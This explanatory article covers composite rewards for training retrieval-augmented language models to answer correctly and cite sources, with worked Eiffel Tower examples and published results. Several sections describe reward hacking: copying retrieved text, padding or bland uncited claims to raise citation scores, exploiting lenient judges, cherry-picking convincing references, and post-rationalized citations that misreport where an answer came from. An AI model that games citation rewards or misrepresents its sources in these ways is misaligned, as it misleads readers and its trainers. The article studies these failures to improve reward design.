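# Composite rewards for training language models to answer faithfully and cite correctly, and how they fail

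## Answers with citations, and how a reward trains them

Many systems that answer questions with a language model first search for relevant passages. The model then writes an answer from those passages, citing the one that supports each sentence. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The citations let a reader check the answer, but language models often get them wrong. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score that covers both what an answer says and how it cites has to combine several measurements into one number, called a composite reward. Most of the published evidence on such rewards dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

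### Four questions about a cited statement

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built and how tall it is. A search returns two passages. Passage A reads, "Construction of the Eiffel Tower began in January 1887 and ended in March 1889." Passage B, from an old guidebook, reads, "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall." The model answers in three sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Passage cited | True today? | Does either passage support it? | Does the cited passage support it? |
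|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders completed the Eiffel Tower in March 1889. | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is 324 metres tall. | A | No | Yes, B does | No |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | None | Yes | No | No citation |

The sentence about height is false, because a new antenna raised the tower to 330 metres in 2022. Passage B supports the sentence, but the citation points to passage A, which gives no height. The sentence about the builder is true, but neither passage supports it. Whether a sentence is true and whether the passages support it are therefore separate questions, and the difference matters in practice. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model whose answers human raters usually found well supported. On a test built around popular misconceptions, the same model's answers were rarely true. Documents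 supported the false answers, but those documents were wrong or described a fictional world.

The table omits a fourth question, whether the model actually used the passage it cites, because readers cannot tell from the answer's text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in earlier training and attached a matching document afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

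To test for that effect, Wallat and colleagues took short statements from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for this kind of task, pasted them into other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the altered document was one the model had judged relevant but never cited, the model now cited it in 57% of the cases where the statement reappeared in its answer. With a random document, the figure was 12%.

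Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on him. After they appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. This happened for 9 to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web text.

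The 57% and the 9 to 15% can't be compared directly, because the two teams used different models, planted different spans and counted different cases. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent reading. Once the words are in the doctored passage, a model told to answer from the passages is arguably following instructions when it cites that passage. Still, if pasting four words into a passage changes which passage the model cites, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

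### Entailment checking, citation recall and citation precision

Of the four questions, the two about support are the easiest to automate. A passage entails a sentence if the passage alone is enough to establish that the sentence is true. Researchers have long trained models to recognise entailment, using pairs of texts that people have labelled, and such a model can serve as a checker of whether a passage supports a sentence. Some checkers return yes or no. Others return a probability, and the user has to choose a threshold above which a sentence counts as supported.

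The standard measures of citation quality use such a checker. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced them as part of ALCE, a benchmark built from three collections of questions. The checker was an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that output yes or no.

Citation recall is the average score of an answer's sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. In the Eiffel Tower answer, the sentence about the date scores 1, the one about the height scores 0 because passage A does not entail it, and the one about the builder scores 0 because it has no citation, so recall is 1/3.

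Citation precision scores each citation separately. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence by itself and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it. The example answer has two citations. The one on the date scores 1. The one on the height scores 0 because its sentence has a recall of 0. The irrelevance test would not catch this citation, since removing it leaves no others to support the sentence, and Gao and colleagues require a recall of 1 for this reason. The answer's precision is therefore 1/2.

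The irrelevance test starts to matter when a sentence has more than one citation. If the model cites both A and B for the tower's height, the two passages together entail the sentence, so recall for the whole answer rises to 2/3. Passage B is sufficient alone and passage A adds nothing, so the citation to A scores 0 and precision is 2/3. Neither measure depends on the tower's real height, so an answer can score perfectly on both while repeating errors from its sources.

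The ALCE checker agreed with human annotators 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Many of the precision errors involve passages that support only part of a sentence. If the other citations together support the whole sentence, the checker marks such a passage as irrelevant, though a person would call it useful. Annotators accepted about a third of the citations that the checker marked as irrelevant. These errors are tolerable when the aim is to rank systems by their average scores. They matter more in a training reward, because the model is rewarded for every error in its favour.

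### From example answers to a reward

Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the form of a cited answer by reproducing examples word by word. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, needed this stage because their starting model, LLaMA-2-7B, put citations on very few of its sentences even with worked examples in the prompt. They trained it on cited answers written by ChatGPT, which were imperfect. In one answer they reproduce, two of the three sentences have no citation, the third cites an irrelevant passage, and the figure needed to answer the question is missing although two passages contained it.

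Better examples would help only a limited amount, because fine-tuning measures how closely the model's words match the example's, and by that measure a citation to the wrong passage differs from a correct one by a single character. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model writes itself on the properties that matter, such as whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

The approach predates automatic checkers. In December 2021, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 records of people answering questions with a web browser. They then trained a second model on human preferences to give each answer and its references a single score. In March 2022, Menick and colleagues followed with GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backed its claims with verbatim quotes, which raters marked as "plausible" and "supported". Nakano and colleagues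 warned that their procedure encouraged the model to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing.

Both projects reduced the judgement to a single number because training requires a way to rank one answer above another. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for content and 0.3 for citations, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. Neither is better on both scores, so they can't be ranked until someone chooses how to weight content against citations. With equal weights, the averages are 0.60 and 0.65, and the better-cited answer wins. If content counts twice as much, the averages are 0.70 and 0.63, and the first answer wins.

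Huang and colleagues loosened the requirement somewhat by rewarding each sentence and each citation separately, at the point where it ends, though they still had to choose the weights. On nearly every measure, this worked better than a single total reward for the whole answer.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage, the amount by which training pushes it up or down:

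advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.224.

| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
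| 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training then makes the words of the upper two answers more likely and those of the lower two less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To limit the change, training caps how much any one update can gain by shifting a word's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03 would yield the same four advantages, so the best of four bad answers is reinforced as strongly as the best of four good ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's trade-offs, noting that when a group's rewards are close together, dividing by their small standard deviation inflates the differences. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing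 from the question.

Every word of an answer also receives the same advantage. If the Eiffel Tower answer earned the 0.7, training raises the probability of its correct citation and its wrong one with the same weight, 0.45. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that training lowers the probability of a well-supported sentence in a low-scoring answer. Some of these errors should cancel out over many questions, because answers with wrong citations score lower on average, but the signal about any single sentence is noisy.

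### Reward hacking, and why one term is not enough

A reward is only a stand-in for what its designers want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true objective. This is nearly unattainable, because they proved that it holds across all possible ways of behaving, including randomised ones, only if one of the two reward functions is constant. When neither is constant, the theorem shows that some change in behaviour would raise the expected score on the stand-in and lower it on the true objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't establish whether the behaviour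 training actually produces will be good or bad, which takes an experiment to determine.

A citation score doesn't depend on whether the answer addresses the question. Without training a model, Gao and colleagues presented the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited the passage they came from. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but correctness, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text, was 18.9, against 40.4 for ChatGPT. Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern with training. When they rewarded Qwen3.5-9B solely for the share of its sentences that the passages support, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, largely through copying, while correctness, measured as before, fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

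Conversely, a reward for content alone can favor answers with poor citations. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer from memory, without passages, and then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence. On a set of how-and-why questions, these answers covered more of the expected claims than answers written from passages (18.6% against 12.0%), so a content reward would have scored them higher, even though their citation recall was much lower (15.5% against 51.1%).

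Khan and Bhuyan tested how such a reward affects citations, using three search agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards centred on a correct final answer. None was detectably less prone than the original model to follow planted words, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. Their samples could reveal a change of about seven percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. They also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas the agents had learned to search for their own.

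In principle, adding a citation score to the content score closes both of these gaps. It does not show whether the model used the source, because an entailment checker tests whether a passage supports a sentence, not how the model produced the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan propose running their planting test during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they have not trained a model that way.

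## Scoring citations against the sources

The citation term is the part of a composite reward that scores an answer's citations. This check can be as simple as searching the text for brackets or as demanding as running an experiment on the model. Training repeats it on every answer the model writes, often hundreds per update, so designers have a strong reason to settle for a check that takes little compute.

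### From well-formed to relied upon

The easiest check to run is whether a citation has the right form. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. One of their smaller rewards gives 0.3 points to any answer with at least one citation in the right tags, even if the cited source does not exist, and the rest for other matters of form. The model reached the maximum for this reward early in training, and the reward contributed little after that.

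Checking that the source exists takes little more work. A program can compare the cited identifier with the list of passages the model retrieved, or check whether the web page loads. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites. It rules out invented papers by requiring the model to choose one that it has already retrieved and that appears in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic literature, though the model can still choose the wrong one.

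Strong models rarely cite broken links. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the research reports of 14 language models. Among the strongest, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77% of the cited claims matched the content of the pages. Rewarding these models for working links would have improved their citations almost not at all.

Relevance is the first level that needs a model's judgement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook page covers Taylor series, so the citation is relevant, but the page defines the series as an infinite sum, which contradicts the claim. A model rewarded for relevance can therefore misreport its sources as long as it stays on their subject.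 Relevance is also hard to judge consistently. Six language models that labelled citations for the same study disagreed on 263 relevance decisions and 115 support decisions, and the relevance disputes most often involved a source on the right topic that contradicted the claim.

A check for support, like the entailment test behind citation recall, catches the Taylor series error but doesn't prevent padding. If the checker reads all the cited passages joined together, a model can pass by citing everything it retrieved, as long as some of it supports the answer. To counter this, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a prompted language model as a judge, which scores how completely the citations cover the reasoning and subtracts up to a full point for irrelevant ones. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, applies a cruder penalty to answers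 with more than 3.5 citations per source.

A supported sentence can also be irrelevant. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which concerns agents that answer hard questions through a series of searches, gives credit for a fact only if the cited pages support it and it connects to the final answer.

None of these checks establishes that the model relied on the source. Testing that requires running the model again with altered passages, as Wallat and colleagues and Khan and Bhuyan did in their planting experiments, so this level of checking takes the most compute. Huang and colleagues give an example from their own trained model that shows the difference. Asked what spin is in quantum mechanics, the model explained spin states from memory and cited two passages, although none of the five it had received mentioned spin states. A support check catches this only because the passages lacked the explanation.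 If one had contained it, the answer would have passed even if the model had still answered from memory.

### Points for every sentence and every citation

The reward that Huang and colleagues designed in 2024 works at the level of support. It has three parts, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

- Correctness: +w1 for each expected fact that appears in the answer, and −w1 for each one missing.
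- Citation recall: +w2 for each sentence that passes the recall test of the ALCE benchmark, and −w2 for every other sentence.
- Citation precision: +w3 for each citation that passes the benchmark's precision test, and −w3 for each one that fails.

All three weights were 0.2. On questions with long lists of answers, the penalty for missing facts stopped once the model had found five.

Suppose the expected facts for the three-sentence answer about the Eiffel Tower in the previous section are "March 1889" and "330 metres". The answer has the date but gives the height as 324 metres, so correctness is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Its citations support one of the three sentences, so recall contributes 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. One of the two citations is good, so precision contributes 0. The total is −0.2.

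Because the reward is a sum rather than an average, every extra sentence with one supporting citation adds 0.4. Including an expected fact the model would otherwise have missed adds the same amount, so one more well-cited sentence can make up for a missing fact. An unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.2 if it has no citation and by 0.4 if it has a wrong one. A model that can't find support for a sentence therefore gets a higher reward by leaving the citation off, and a still higher one by dropping the sentence.

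These incentives follow from how the reward is calculated, but they did little visible harm in practice. A limit of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) kept answers short, and even without the correctness reward, the average answer to an ambiguous factual question grew only from 51 to 56 tokens.

Removing parts of the reward had clearer effects. On the same questions, dropping both citation rewards cut citation recall from 77.7% to 49.5%, while the share of expected answers found rose only from 40.2% to 41.3%. Dropping the correctness reward raised citation recall slightly, to 79.4%, and barely changed correctness. The correctness reward mattered more on questions whose answers are lists, where dropping it cut the share of expected answers found, counting at most five per question, from 17.5% to 12.6%.

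### Where the reward arrives

Huang and colleagues give the model this reward after each sentence and each citation, except for the correctness part, which comes at the end of the answer. They call this approach fine-grained and compare it with a whole-answer version, in which the model receives the total at the end.

They also compared reinforcement learning, using PPO, with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidates and then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on the best one. For whole-answer rejection sampling, they generated 16 complete answers and kept the highest-scoring. For the fine-grained version, they built answers sentence by sentence, repeatedly generating two continuations for each of eight partial answers and keeping the best eight of the resulting 16.

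The table gives results on two test sets, ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) and ELI5 (mostly how-and-why questions). All figures are percentages.

| Training of LLaMA-2-7B | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, whole-answer | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
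| Reinforcement learning, fine-grained | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, whole-answer | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| Rejection sampling, fine-grained | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Both methods, whole-answer | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Both methods, fine-grained | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

With reinforcement learning alone, fine-grained rewards improved citation precision by about two points and raised or lowered recall by half a point. Precision improved more with rejection sampling, by five to six points, but choosing among continuations after every sentence is a better way to search for good answers as well as a finer reward. The evidence that sentence-by-sentence rewards help reinforcement learning is therefore modest.

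Rejection sampling beat reinforcement learning on most of these measures, and combining the two gave the best citations. Some of rejection sampling's lead may be due to how its training answers were chosen. Huang and colleagues selected them with the same 11-billion-parameter entailment model that they used in the final tests, but used a smaller model during reinforcement learning to save time.

The best model's citation skills carried over to ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions absent from training. Its citations supported 66.1% of its sentences, up from 51.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The share of its claims that were factual barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

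They read 30 of this model's answers to look for remaining errors, and the percentages they report correspond to 19 citation errors. In ten the model misread a single passage, in two it combined several passages wrongly, in six it cited irrelevant passages, and in one it mixed up passage numbers. One misreading turned the title of a singer's solo album into the name of a band. Most of the errors came from misreading the sources, which a reward can penalise without identifying what the model misread.

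### The DR Tulu citation reward

Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu-8B on Qwen3-8B and first released it in late 2025. It finds its own sources and writes reports of nearly 1,900 words with about 36 citations, whereas LLaMA-2-7B was given five passages and wrote a few sentences. They taught DR Tulu-8B the format by supervised fine-tuning on some 16,000 example research sessions, many of them written by GPT-5, and then trained it with a variant of GRPO for 4,000 steps.

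The citation reward starts by splitting an answer into claims, each with the identifiers of the sources it cites, if any. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then rates every claim. The names recall and precision return here with new definitions:

- Recall, r, is 1 if the cited texts, joined together, fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. For a claim without citations, r is 1 if the judge thinks it needs none and 0 if it does.
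- Precision, p, is 1 if the joined texts are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. For a claim without citations, p is always 1.

The two combine into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either one is low:

F1 = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0

citation reward = 0.6 × (average F1 over all claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved source)

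If the answer cites nothing, the share of matching identifiers counts as 0.

Suppose a report on the Eiffel Tower makes four claims and cites only passage A, which says that construction began in January 1887 and ended in March 1889.

| Claim | Cites | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders completed the tower in March 1889. | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work began in January 1887, and the public first climbed the tower in May 1889. | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
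| The tower is 324 metres tall. | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is one of the best-known buildings in the world. | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 2.67 / 4 = 0.67. The only identifier cited is genuine, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80. If the judge marked the last claim as needing a citation, that claim's F1 would drop to 0 and the reward to 0.65. If the claim about height cited an invented passage instead of A, half the cited identifiers would be genuine and the reward would be 0.60.

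### What the formulas leave open

The weaknesses below are deductions from the formulas, not behaviour that Shao and colleagues report.

Precision measures only whether the cited text is relevant to the claim, and it almost never affects the score. A text that even partly supports a claim must be relevant to it, so precision is 1 whenever recall is above 0. When recall is 0, F1 is 0 regardless of precision. Unless the judge's ratings are inconsistent, a cited claim therefore scores 1, 0.67 or 0, depending only on recall.

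Superfluous citations therefore don't lower the score. If the model cites passage A for the completion date and adds five genuine passages about other monuments, the joined text still supports the claim and is still relevant. The precision test that Huang and colleagues used scores each citation separately and would subtract 0.2 for each of the five.

An answer also earns points for citing sources that exist, even if they don't support its claims. If every claim cites a real passage that doesn't support it, the average F1 is 0, but the answer still earns 0.4.

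The scoring is even more lenient toward uncited claims. An answer with one well-supported claim and nine sentences that the judge excuses from citation scores the full 1.0, while an answer with ten cited claims, eight fully supported and two partly, scores 0.96. A model could raise its citation reward by replacing specific claims with bland ones. The content term should discourage this, since bland sentences satisfy few criteria about what a report must contain.

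How much these loopholes matter depends on the judge's instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted the reward for another 8-billion-parameter research model and printed its prompts, which may differ from the originals. Its judge does not require citations for introductions, transitions, restatements of the question or summaries of claims already cited. The citation reward therefore does not penalise a summary that overstates those claims.

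Their definition of full support requires the source to back only most of the statement, so small unsupported additions can pass. But it also describes the matching parts of the two texts as "almost identical", so a faithful paraphrase may score lower than a copied sentence. Partial support allows a small part of the statement to contradict the source, so the Taylor series claim, which is wrong in a single word, could receive an F1 of 0.67.

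Zhu and colleagues also extended the part worth 0.4. They discount cited spans of fewer than four words or 18 characters, which prevents a model from earning full credit by attaching citations to fragments. They also give extra credit for spreading citations through the text and for citing at least six different sources. Both bonuses depend only on positions and counts, so a model can earn them without reading the sources any better.

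### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu's content term comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. The judge scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the total is:

rubric score = (sum of weight × judge's score) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer that shows the fault loses points.

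Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model writes criteria from the results. These criteria are used throughout training, and new ones are added along the way. At every step, a language model reads the eight answers that the model being trained has just written to the same question, along with what that model found in its searches, and proposes one to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse. The program discards any new criterion on which all eight answers score the same, and for each question it keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the widest spread of scores. This suits GRPO, because a criterion that every answer meets barely changes the advantages.

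Searching before writing the criteria makes them more concrete. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that state a fact the answer should contain from those that only name a topic. They found that 22% of criteria written without search stated a fact, compared with 56% of those written with search and 52% of those written during training.

The kind of criteria affected the results, though the gains were small. Training an early version of the model for 500 steps with fixed criteria raised its average over four benchmarks from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with criteria written without search, and to 56.7 with criteria based on search. In a longer comparison, letting the criteria change added as much as two more points.

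Criteria that change during training can also penalise tricks that nobody foresaw. For example, Shao and colleagues note that a model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text verbatim, and that a new negative criterion can mark such answers down. They demonstrate this with a different fault, which arose when they trained a model repeatedly on one request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, and some answers were Python code. Criteria against irrelevant code soon appeared, and such answers became rarer than in a run with one fixed criterion.

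Copying may be harder to catch this way. The program draws new criteria from differences among eight answers and drops any that don't separate them. If all eight copied to the same degree, they would score the same on a criterion against copying, and the program would drop it. The method can therefore suppress copying only while some answers copy more than others. This too is a deduction, not a reported result.

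### How much the citation reward contributed

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, from 65.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5, and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4 on precision and 43.1 on recall. DR Tulu's score on the benchmark's rubric for answer content also rose, from 81.4 to 92.4. A GPT model supplied the training reward and a Gemini model graded the benchmark, so the gains don't come only from fitting the model that supplied the reward.

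It is less clear that the citation reward produced these gains. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650, because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They then split a run at that point and continued it to step 1,300 with and without the reward. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On ScholarQA-CS2, where citation precision and recall make up half the score, the run scored 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. They concluded that the rubric was the main source of the gains.

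That conclusion holds for the steps they tested, but both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. But later in the main run, citations got worse, and the team turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until the run ended at step 4,000. A model that has learned to cite well probably keeps doing so for hundreds of steps and then starts to get worse. No run left out the citation reward from the beginning, so we don't know how much of the 25-point rise in precision came from it.

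A higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark scores. The model trained without supervised fine-tuning earned more reward during reinforcement learning than the standard version, but scored much lower on the benchmarks. One explanation the paper suggests is that the model had learned to write the kind of answer the training judge scored highly.

### Checking facts across sources instead

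Both designs so far check whether the cited text supports the sentence. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on individual facts. Its method, RioRAG, breaks information into short facts, called nuggets, and verifies them across several sources. It needs no example answers from a stronger model, and it improved factual recall and faithfulness on two benchmarks, LongFact and RAGChecker.

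Comparing sources can expose a claim that rests on a single bad source. If the passages about the Eiffel Tower included a recent page giving its height as 330 metres, the old guidebook's figure of 324 would stand out, whereas an ordinary citation check would accept it. But verifying a fact across sources doesn't establish that the citation beside it points to the right source, so a system whose readers will follow the citations still needs to check them separately.

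### Entailment models and prompted judges

Huang and colleagues checked citations with an entailment model, and Shao and colleagues used a prompted judge, which is a general language model given written instructions. An entailment model is usually small enough to run on the same machines as the training. A prompted judge costs more per decision, but it can answer questions that entailment doesn't cover, such as whether a sentence needs a citation.

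Each step of DR Tulu's training produced eight answers to each of 32 questions, or 256 answers. With 36 cited claims per answer and separate calls for recall and precision, scoring the citations would take about 18,000 calls per step, before counting uncited claims. This rough estimate assumes one citation per claim and reports as long as the finished model's.

A more expensive judge is not necessarily better. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on a single long report with 624 claim-citation pairs, after planting errors in about 60% of the claims. In the table, F1 combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. Costs are relative to the cheapest judge.

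| Judge | Relative cost | F1, relevance | F1, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

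The differences on support are within the margin of error, so the test gives no reason to pay 49 times as much for that check. One of the cheapest judges came first on relevance.

For training, the kind of error a judge makes matters more than its F1 score. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini have nearly the same F1, but GPT-OSS-120B is stricter. It rejected 47% of the citations that did support their claims, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. Only 18.4% of the 624 pairs, about 115, were supported. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12 of the 509 unsupported citations (2%) and GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 (14%).

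Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is judges rejecting good citations. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but by this calculation GPT-5.4-mini made more than three times as many errors by accepting bad citations as by rejecting good ones. A lenient judge is more dangerous in a reward, because the model being trained can learn which bad citations the judge accepts. A strict judge wastes good examples and may teach the model to cite less or to hedge. If it rejects paraphrases, it will also favour copying.

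The ranking is fragile. GPT-5-mini leads on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, but both were among the six models that proposed the labels used to score them, though a person reviewed every label. On the cases where the six models disagreed and the reviewer settled the answer, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance. On support, Opus fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini came first with 0.780.

This test did not include an entailment model, so it does not directly compare the two kinds of checker. The ALCE entailment model agreed with people 85.1% of the time on citation recall, and GPT-5.4-mini's errors imply roughly 85% agreement on support, but these rates describe different tasks. The second rate is also only about three points above the 82% that a judge would score by rejecting every citation in a report with so few good ones.

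Training results suggest that a modest judge can be good enough. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of DR Tulu's training, using Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, to write the criteria and judge the answers. The average benchmark score rose from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. On ScholarQA-CS2, the gap was only half a point. This run covered a quarter of the full training, and the citation reward was active for the first 650 steps, so it does not show whether a weak judge would stay reliable over thousands of steps as the model learns what the judge misses. Before training, a designer can at least have people label a sample of citations from the model's own answers and count how often the checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects one.

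## Scoring content and citations against a reference answer

The rewards described so far check citations by having a model read the sources. A designer can skip that step if every training question comes with a reference answer and citations that people have written or checked in advance. A program then compares the trained model's answer with the reference, using a small text encoder and some counting. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, with one reward term for content and one for citations.

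### Citations that name a sentence and a relation

After each sentence of its answer, GenProve writes one or more triples. A triple names a document, a sentence in that document, and the relation between that source sentence and the answer. There are three relations:

- Quotation: the answer copies all or part of the source's wording, with at most small grammatical changes.
- Compression: the answer condenses longer content from one or more source sentences.
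- Inference: the answer draws a conclusion that the source supports but does not state.

Documents and sentences are numbered from 0. If document 0 is the passage saying that construction of the Eiffel Tower began in January 1887 and ended in March 1889, the sentence "Construction of the Eiffel Tower ended in March 1889" would carry the triple (0, 0, quotation). "Construction took just over two years" would carry (0, 0, inference). Readers can use the label to judge how much checking a sentence needs, since an inference takes more thought to check than a quotation.

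The three labels come from *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for tracing finished texts back to their sources. Wei and colleagues dropped TROVE's fourth label, "others", which covers cases such as contradiction, as rare and vague.

People often disagree about these labels. Different annotators labelled the same tenth of the TROVE examples, and their agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 for the relation, depending on the language and the number of documents, and from 0.60 to 0.74 for which source sentences an answer came from. The relation is therefore the least reliable part of a triple, even when people assign it.

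### The ReFInE data

Wei and colleagues built ReFInE, a dataset of reference answers with triples, from a public collection of questions, retrieved documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence. Three annotators then removed or corrected badly formed examples, and three experts checked that the cited sentences fully supported the answer and that each relation was right. Documents average 89 words, and answers average 94 words and 7.64 triples over about four sentences.

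ReFInE is smaller than it first appears. The paper lists 12,540 instances for supervised fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing, but these seem to be counts of triples rather than answers. Elsewhere it gives a total of 22,138 triples and an average of 7.64 per answer, which works out to about 2,900 answers. The reported percentages of correctly formatted test answers are also all consistent with a test set of 658 answers. If the listed instances are triples, the model saw roughly 1,600 example answers during fine-tuning and about 700 questions during reinforcement learning.

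The human checks were necessary because GPT-4o is poor at distinguishing inference from compression. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on TROVE with retrieved candidate sentences, it labelled 299 of 672 inferences correctly and mislabelled 311 as compressions.

The checks also missed at least one serious error. Wei and colleagues illustrate the inference label with an example about who has scored the most hat-tricks in football's Premier League. In the source, Alan Shearer and Sergio Agüero have eleven each, Robbie Fowler has nine, and Thierry Henry and Michael Owen have eight each, but the reference answer lists all five players with eleven. A model that read the source correctly would earn a lower content reward than one that reproduced the mistake.

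### The content term

The content term compares each sentence of the model's answer with the reference in two steps. The first finds the reference sentence closest in meaning. An encoder turns every sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

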